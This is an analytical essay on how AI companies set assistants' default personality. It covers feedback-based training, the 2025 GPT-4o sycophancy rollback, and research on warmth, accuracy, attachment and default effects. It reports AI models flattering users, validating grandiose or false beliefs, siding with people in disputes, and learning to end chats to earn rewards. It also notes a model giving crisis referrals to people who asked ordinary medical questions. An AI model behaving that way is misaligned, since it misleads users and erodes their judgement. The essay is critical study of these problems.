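A population like the one in the proof shows why. Suppose one of many possible replies is warm. For 5 per cent of users, the warm reply is worth 1 and the others nothing. For the other 95 per cent, the warm reply is worth nothing and each of the others about 0.021. With *β* at 5, the small group chooses the warm reply more than 99 per cent of the time, and the large group rejects it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly. On average, the warm reply is worth 0.05 and each of the others 0.02, but a company couldn't detect this difference even with unlimited comparisons.

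RLHF can do worse than this limit. When *β* is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice the limit, and the requirement to stay close to the original model can make the distortion grow exponentially with *β*. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit by looking for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. All these figures describe worst cases, in populations constructed to be difficult. No company appears to have published an estimate of distortion for its own assistant.

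Gölz and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' choices between anonymous replies. The top-ranked model could serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

Companies can reduce the loss by collecting more than choices. Slider ratings like PRISM's record how strongly people feel, though people who feel equally strongly may give different ratings. Information about the user also helps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per person but can give different groups different options. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix.

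### Who gives feedback and who stays silent

The choice of raters affects who benefits. PRISM simulated letting samples of 100 Americans pick one model for everybody. When the sample was entirely white, the population as a whole appeared to do slightly better than with a representative sample, but non-white participants did worse. A company can correct for this when it recruits raters, but it has much less control over which users click a feedback button.

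*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what happens when a company trains on those clicks. The researchers work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they say goodbye.

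The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. In its training data, every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. A plain answer that fully satisfied a user who didn't give it a heart therefore got the same label as one that annoyed them.

They then trained three versions of the assistant. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, but the prediction of hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and the highest by 28 per cent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4 per cent at the middle weight and 16 per cent at the highest.

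The 28 per cent rise was small in absolute terms, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, or 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies. More than 99.8 per cent of replies still got no heart. The people who read those replies also got the bubblier tone, and these figures don't show whether they liked it.

The assistant also learned to end conversations, because replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent at the highest weight. In one exchange, the assistant answered a user's gibberish with repeated farewells.

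Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. The correlation is also little help in understanding people who return every day but never react.

Uneven feedback can favour a style that few people want. Suppose that users give hearts only to replies in exactly the style they want. Of the 100 users, the 20 who want the warmest style, style 10, give a heart to one in 100 such replies, and the other 80 give a heart to one in 1,000. If each user received 1,000 replies in each style, style 2 would collect 60 hearts, style 5 would collect 20 and style 10 would collect 200. A company that chose the default by counting hearts would choose style 10, even though it has by far the largest total loss.

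### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already updated it five times since its launch in May 2024, mainly to change its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI meant this update to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

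In the second account, dated 2 May, OpenAI explains that it had combined several training adjustments, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the shift worse.

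Eder and colleagues' experiment suggests why feedback would do that. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy and warm than one that disagreed, and agreement mattered more than a matching personality. A user may click thumbs-up because they liked the tone, found the answer helpful or were told they were right, and the company can't tell which from the click.

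The new version did well in most of OpenAI's checks before launch. Its scores on standard test questions, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in the live test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had explicitly discouraged it in its Model Spec and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

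The warning came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but several said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

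The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Over the weekend, users posted examples. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

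By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and anyone who used the default model that weekend got the new personality without asking for it.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Nolan quotes, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then angered Coca-Cola's customers. She guessed that people prefer a flattering reply when they see it beside a plainer one, but hate constant flattery. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues supports the general idea, since the warmer versions became less appealing with use.

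Time may not be the whole explanation, because complaints spread within three days and OpenAI's test users had used the new model in real conversations, not only judged pairs of replies. Averaging the test results may also have hidden strong dislike among a minority of users. If nine users in ten liked the new version slightly more and the tenth found it unbearable, most measures of approval would still have gone up. OpenAI has not published the results in enough detail to check this. It also has not shown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the behavior users complained about, which would require training the same model without those ratings.

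OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and let concerns about personality block a launch even when the live tests look good. But the April correction had depended heavily on people who complained in public. Like users who click thumbs-up, they are not a random sample of users, and neither were the subscribers whose complaints persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o that August.

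## What a warmer default does to accuracy, judgement and dependence

A company can learn from ratings and complaints how users like its assistant's manner, but users can only report effects they notice. Someone who gets a kind, confident and wrong answer about a medicine may well click thumbs-up. To find the effects users miss, researchers have varied how warm an assistant is and measured its factual errors, its influence on people's judgement and how attached they become to it.

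### Factual errors

The main evidence that warmth reduces accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then used the rewritten replies to train GPT-4o itself and four models with downloadable parameters, the smallest of which was Llama-8b.

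Each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine before and after this training. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and errors increased in all five models. The range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average.

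The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, a wrong belief or both. This changed how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

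| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Users' anger or happiness made no clear difference to the gap.

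Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79 per cent of the comparisons. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced warmth's average effect on the error rate only to 7.0 points.

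These results are good evidence that training a model to be very warm can cause errors, but they don't show what a slightly warmer default would do. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions, which asked for replies "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend". That is probably warmer than the default of any general-purpose assistant. When the researchers put similar instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models to be warmer, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

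Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They then trained one version of each model on warm rewrites and another on ChatGPT's original replies, a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had not made. If warmth causes the errors, the second version should make fewer of them.

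Shi and colleagues found that training a model to be warm often made it no less accurate than training it to be neutral. They trained warm and neutral versions of three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and tested them on questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Across the nine comparisons, the warm version scored higher than the neutral one in four, lower in four and the same in one. Neutral training alone cut one model's score on a mathematics test from 82 to 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

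That explanation fits Shi and colleagues' results better than the earlier ones from Ibrahim and colleagues. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept their mathematical ability, and the cold versions, trained on the same conversations, lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and much smaller models on average, so general damage from the training could have hidden an effect of tone. Two of their three tests were also multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for answers in the model's own words, which leave more room to soften a correction. On TriviaQA, their only test with open answers, two of Shi and colleagues' warm models scored 4 points below their neutral versions and the third scored 9 points above.

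Shi and colleagues also used system prompts to vary the amount of warmth. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on the mathematics test fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. With Llama, the warm prompt from the earlier study halved the score for medical reasoning but raised the mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model to reason. The effect of warmth on accuracy therefore depends on the model and the task, so a company can't assume another company's result applies to its own assistant. Neither team tested a model released in 2026.

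A persona can also change an answer without making it wrong. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) gave one model 17 characters, each defined only by a written description, and asked them all the same questions. Every character answered the factual questions correctly. When asked about a colleague who kept taking credit for the user's work, a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested similar wording. But only the sceptical one also said to keep evidence, consider whether the colleague was careless or malicious, and go to a manager if necessary.

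Brennan and Cheong asked each character each question once, in a single long conversation, so chance could explain some of these differences. If the pattern holds, a test that counts correct answers would miss it, because neither piece of advice contains an error. But a user with a warm default might not hear that they should keep the emails.

### Judgement in personal disputes

Many of the questions people ask an assistant have no answer that can be marked right or wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when someone in a quarrel asks who is right. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that every one of the writers was in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions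 in 51 per cent of cases.

The Decoder describes one of the replies, to someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that took one side or the other. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

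People who received the affirming replies felt more certain they were right, by 1.5 to 2.0 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.0 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had been told they were wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those the assistant had affirmed.

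Yet the participants preferred the replies that affirmed them, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some described the flattering assistant as "objective" or "fair". A company that used these ratings to train its assistant would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

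The researchers compared an assistant that affirmed people with one that disapproved, and included none in between, so the gap could come partly from the disapproval. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after a single conversation, not what they did later.

The most useful result for choosing a default personality comes from one of the imagined-dispute experiments, with 804 participants. Half read replies in a warm, human-like style and half in a neutral, machine-like one. The verdict in the reply affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the style had no detectable effect on either.

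The contrast between the two styles may have been weaker than it sounds, because people tend to find even neutral chatbots warm. In another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated a warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on average and a neutral one 4.78, which was still above the scale's midpoint. The null result is still informative, because the experiment that produced it easily detected the effect of the verdict.

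This fits with the findings on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues wrote the verdict and the tone separately, so a warm reply could give the same verdict as a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, which also changed the content of their answers. A friendly tone seems fairly harmless to judgement if the verdict stays the same, but making a model friendlier can change the verdict.

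### Attachment and heavy use

A default personality affects people over months, so one conversation can't show whether they come to depend on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary text chat, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

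The comparison between the two voices is this trial's closest test of warmth. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the professional voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness was 0.04 points lower than with text for the professional voice and 0.03 points lower for the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 4. These differences are tiny, and they give no sign that the warmer, engaging voice made people more dependent than the professional one.

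Time with the chatbot was a much stronger predictor. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to chat, so these differences don't show that heavy use caused the harm. Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

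The effects of manner and heavy use are also hard to separate completely, because an assistant's manner can affect how much people use it. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out any harm that a warm manner does by keeping them talking. But a cool manner did not seem to protect heavy users, since heavy users of the professional voice reported less socialising and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

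Loneliness fell slightly among participants overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

Kirk and colleagues separated manner from use more cleanly in the month-long British trial described in the last section. Everyone had the same schedule, and only the assistant's manner, the topic and its memory of past chats varied. The researchers also measured attachment, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, the relationship-seeking versions raised these measures above the levels for the relationship-avoiding ones:

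| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 |
| Relying on the assistant | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend instead of a tool | 14.5 |

People grew most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking assistant, not the most extreme version. They also found the moderate version most engaging, so a company that set its default by ratings would tend to pick the version that produces the most attachment. When Kirk and colleagues rated 100 existing models on the same relationship-seeking scale, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the level where attachment peaked. Newer models were scoring higher each year.

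Attachment is not in itself a harm, but the researchers were worried because sadness at parting grew over the month while people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and felt less understood. They sorted participants by how each person's answers changed and found that 23 per cent wanted the assistant more while liking it less. By their estimate, giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would put one more person in that group. If the conversations were also about personal matters, the number would fall to 11.

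The trial found no sign that the relationship-seeking versions helped or harmed people's mental health or social lives within the month. Discussing emotional subjects rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

These results also reflect more than warmth. The relationship-seeking versions claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user. A company could forbid both while keeping a friendly tone, but the trial doesn't show how much of the attachment would remain.

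### What users gain from warmth

In the same trial, people felt better after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this benefit faded over the month. They also felt better understood and were more willing to talk about themselves. Kirk and colleagues counted that willingness as a concern. It can help someone get useful advice about a debt or a symptom they would otherwise hide, but it also gives the company more private information.

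At the end of the trial, participants could choose to spend time saying goodbye to the assistant. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for every other version. Because only the coldest version had this effect, a company could make its default considerably cooler before running into the problem.

These participants came from the general population, and most were not in distress. For people who are, the experiments mainly show how replies differ, not how they affect the people who read them. When Shi and colleagues tested replies to mental health questions, warm training raised one model's average empathy score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 3.47 to 4.28 and another's from 3.55 to 4.49. Neutral training lowered both. In a separate test, they put medical questions inside emotional messages. The original Llama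 model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and it sometimes gave the user details of crisis services instead of answering. An upset person with an ordinary medical question could reasonably feel brushed off by such a reply.

Encouragement may also help people persist with something difficult. Shi and colleagues give the example of a student who has spent hours on a mathematics problem, feels stupid and asks for help. A bare solution might end the student's interest in the subject, while a few kind words might keep them working. The researchers scored only whether the answer was right, and no trial in this section tracked whether learners carried on.

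### Warmth without sycophancy

A warm reply can still disagree with the user, as some did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested how often current models are both warm and honest. In their example, a team leader is angry about a missed deadline, believes a colleague missed it on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A reply is sycophantic if it accepts the accusation without evidence, and cold if it corrects the draft but ignores the leader's frustration.

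The researchers wrote 500 such scenarios. In each, one language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and another scored the replies. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed between 26 and 64 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven were cold in no more than 5.5 per cent of the scenarios that tested for coldness. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was cold in 26 per cent of them, but it was also the least sycophantic. Nearly all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so a test with only one message would have missed most of it.

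Then the researchers told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but they also became colder. Four of the models were tested with a third prompt, which asked for the same firmness together with proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had shared. The results for two of them show the pattern:

| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic (%) | Cold (%) |
|---|---|---|
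| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

The balanced prompt removed most of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy without making the model colder, which means that much of the sycophancy in the ordinary condition was not needed for warmth. Some trade-off remained, because the accuracy prompt produced the least sycophancy in all four models.

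The failure rates are higher than users would see in everyday chats, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a separate test had shown to be difficult. They also adjusted the balanced prompt by hand until it scored well on their own rules, so it may do worse elsewhere. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates, since every prompt was tested on the same scenarios.

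What developers reward in post-training also seems to matter a great deal. In a single training run by Shi and colleagues, a small model trained with a reward centred on empathy became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about what it believed.

They had more success with training that matched the tone to the task. They wrote 4,803 examples with a direct tone for mathematics and law, a firm one for questions that invite agreement, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on warm answers to the same questions. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. Uniformly warm training lowered the honesty score on this test for all three models, from 50 to 27 per cent for Llama. The models trained on varied tones scored higher than the warm ones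 for all three, with Llama at 42 per cent.

Varied training did not solve sycophancy, however. On a test with a forced choice between agreeing with the user and not, Llama still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 per cent of the time, down from 96. Varied training also produced somewhat less warmth than uniformly warm training. The uniformly warm version came first in 17 of 18 empathy comparisons, which covered three models and six scoring methods.

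Anthropic reports a larger improvement in a commercial model. It had found that Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they didn't, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic made it harder for the model to stay neutral after hearing one side of a story. It wrote training examples for relationship advice, where the problem was worst. Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects.

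A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming colder, as all eight did under the accuracy prompt, so we can't tell from a halved rate of sycophancy alone whether Claude stayed as warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. To test either approach, a company would have to score the new model for both warmth and accuracy over several messages with users who are upset, mistaken and insistent.

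## Who pays for a bad default, and for changing it

A badly chosen default personality can harm four groups, and the one the company sees most clearly is probably harmed the least. Suppose an assistant is warm by default and tends to take the user's side.

| Who pays | What they lose | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Users who switch to a cooler manner | A few minutes of effort | A changed setting |
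| Users who dislike the warmth but keep it | A little patience with every reply | Ordinary use |
| Users who like the warmth and come to harm from it | Accuracy, judgement or independence | Good ratings and frequent use |
| Other people, such as the user's partner in a quarrel | Perhaps an apology | Nothing |

A company that uses settings data to judge a default by how many people leave it counts only the users who switch. In the example of 100 users, with the default at 2, the switching cost at 1 and 34 per cent of each group passive, about 26 of the 40 who want a warmer assistant switch. Together they lose 26. The other 14 or so never think of changing the default, and they lose 496, which is 95 per cent of the total.

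Complaints reveal a little more dissatisfaction than switching does, because someone can complain without switching. But the user has to notice the assistant's manner, suspect it could be different and care enough to write. People who enjoy being told they are right have no reason to complain, and the partner in the quarrel may not know an assistant was involved.

In one fraud case, few people left or complained about an arrangement that harmed nearly all of them. *Bad choice design can be particularly harmful for less educated individuals* (LSE Business Review, 2018) describes Suntasia, an American telemarketing firm that signed up nearly a million people for worthless subscriptions and charged their bank accounts every month until they cancelled. Victims paid $239 on average. Thousands complained to the authorities or a consumer body, but they were at most about 1% of those signed up.

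In a case the US Federal Trade Commission brought in 2007, the court cancelled recent customers' subscriptions unless they asked to continue, and continued earlier customers' subscriptions unless they cancelled. A letter explained this to both groups. Of the recent customers, 99.8 per cent let their subscriptions end. Of the earlier customers, who had to phone or post a form to cancel, 36.8 per cent did. Anyone who took staying as a sign of satisfaction would have concluded that most of the earlier customers wanted the subscription.

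Many of Suntasia's customers had presumably overlooked a charge on their bank statements. People read an assistant's replies, so an irritating manner is easier to notice than a stray charge. Harm from a manner the user enjoys may be no easier to notice than the charge.

### Who stays with a default that doesn't suit them

In the Suntasia case, the letter helped customers in better-off neighbourhoods more than those in poorer, less educated ones. Among customers who got no letter, those in the poorer neighbourhoods were 2.3 percentage points more likely to cancel. Among customers told to act in the five-paragraph letter, those in the better-off neighbourhoods were 6.5 points more likely to cancel.

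Pension records show a similar pattern. Madrian and Shea found that low earners were the most likely to keep the default savings rate, but a low rate may have suited them. In *Who Is Easier to Nudge?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) separated preference from delay by looking at how quickly people left the default in ten large companies. Suppose 20 employees move to a 5 per cent rate in one month and 15 in the next. If those who want that rate have the same chance of moving each month, the chance must be a quarter, and 80 people must have wanted the rate at the start. The speed of leaving therefore indicates how many people want a given rate before they have all switched to it.

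Among employees who wanted a different rate, low earners were 10.2 percentage points more likely than high earners to be on the default after two years. Adjusting for differences in the rates each group preferred reduced the gap only to 7.1 points. Younger employees were also slower to leave the default than older ones, while men and women hardly differed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the slower groups procrastinated more, knew less or trusted the default more. Those groups may also have had less to lose from a wrong rate.

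One British firm's default was probably wrong for nearly everyone. It put 12 per cent of pay into the pension, although the employer topped up only contributions above that level. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that 25 per cent of employees were still on the default after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed earned about a third less than would be predicted from the contribution rates their colleagues chose. Low earners who left chose rates further from 12 per cent than high earners did, which suggests that the default suited low earners worse even though they were less likely to leave it.

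Two-thirds of the same employees kept the default investment fund throughout that year. The researchers suggest that people had some idea how much to save but little idea where to invest, though the fund may also have suited many of them. Choosing an assistant's personality could resemble either the saving decision or the investment decision. Most people can tell when a reply annoys them, but someone who has used only one kind of assistant may not know what to ask for instead.

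In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) ran six studies on decisions about credit cards, shopping, retirement and health during the pandemic. Defaults and similar techniques had more influence on people with lower social status, less knowledge of the subject or weaker numeracy. Good defaults therefore narrowed the gap between these people and everyone else, and the gap was wider under bad defaults than under good ones. This appears to be partly because people who feel unsure or anxious about a decision work out their preferences on the spot and rely on whatever the design puts in front of them.

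The evidence on software is old and less consistent. Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) found in *User Customization of a Word Processor* that 92 per cent of the people they studied had customised something, so users do adjust a tool they work with all day. UIE's *Do users change their settings?* (2011) reports that age and occupation made no difference to who changed their settings. Automatic saving was off by default in Microsoft's software because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, expecting someone to supply the real defaults later, and nobody did. The people UIE studied had assumed that Microsoft switched it off for a good reason.

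No comparable figures seem to exist for assistants, so we can only infer that poorer or less educated users are more likely to be stuck with a personality they dislike. Some of the pension results may not carry over. Young workers are slow to change a savings rate, but they may be the quickest to tell a chatbot to stop using emojis. Asking for shorter replies also requires no arithmetic, unlike choosing a savings rate. The link with knowledge is the most likely to hold, because users who don't know that they can change an assistant's manner have no reason to try.

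If it does hold, the users who give a company feedback on its default poorly represent the users who keep it. Beshears and colleagues argue that a default should cater most to people likely to accept it passively for a long time, and give little weight to groups it hardly affects. A company that responds to power users on social media does nearly the opposite.

### Minors and people in distress

OpenAI and Character.AI no longer rely on teenagers to change a default manner that could harm them. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. ChatGPT should set clearer boundaries with them, refuse sexualised or violent role-play, decline to help them hide harm from others, and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk. In August 2026, the company added guidance on what kind of relationship an assistant should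 have with a teenager. Character.AI, a companion app, went further and announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides (Keeman and Keeman, 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*).

A separate default for teenagers shifts some of the burden to adults. By January 2026, OpenAI was estimating in most markets whether users were under 18, and some of those estimates will be wrong. Adults misclassified as teenagers get restrictions meant for minors, and teenagers misclassified as adults lose that protection. The adults are much more likely to complain, since the teenagers may prefer the adult default. If OpenAI adjusted its system only in response to complaints, it would gradually treat more teenagers as adults.

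For people in distress, the assistant's behavior changes based on the conversation rather than the account. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In October, it retrained GPT-5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to handle signs of acute distress, and began sending many of these conversations to that model instead. OpenAI also added a root-level rule to the Model Spec against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users can't opt out of these measures, so they are stricter than defaults.

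There is some evidence that newer models respond better to people in danger. Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted conversations, running each one five times per model. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. For recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did somewhat worse at avoiding advice better left to a professional, scoring 9.28 against GPT-4o's 9.70.

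That teenager could have found GPT-4o comforting and rated it highly. But the same rerouting also affects an adult who is sad but in no danger, and who chose GPT-4o because they liked its company when they felt low. This user loses the personality they chose in the conversation where it matters most to them. Until their systems get better at telling these users apart, companies can protect more people in danger only by also rerouting more people who are safe.

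### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back towards warmth

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Most users lost access to the old model, and many found GPT-5 cold.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the next nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent said they depended on it, for example in their work. One user, who had called the assistant Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice as a huge blow. The protest was therefore about more than tone, since GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in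 what it could do and how it did it.

Some users objected to losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Of the posts with the strongest language about coercion, 52 per cent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of those with little or no such language, though the first group had only 31 posts. Lai argues that people protested because they couldn't leave. They saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so moving to a competitor would not have brought it back. For a few days users had no way to opt out, so a count of opt-outs would have missed these protesters.

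All these posts came from 381 accounts. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers. After that, the change mainly hurt people who liked GPT-4o's manner and didn't subscribe.

OpenAI responded to the rest of the complaint by changing the default. The launch announcement of 12 November, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes the model as warmer and more conversational by default. In one sample, a stressed user asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 starts with "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress", and GPT-5.1 with "I've got you, Ron". Anyone who had been glad to lose that sort of opening now had to switch away from the default. Paying users could keep GPT-5 for three more months, and OpenAI promised generous transition periods in future.

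On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed its default personality again, making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the replies more measured. The second change didn't necessarily reverse the first, since a reply can be both, but users who had just got used to one style were already getting another.

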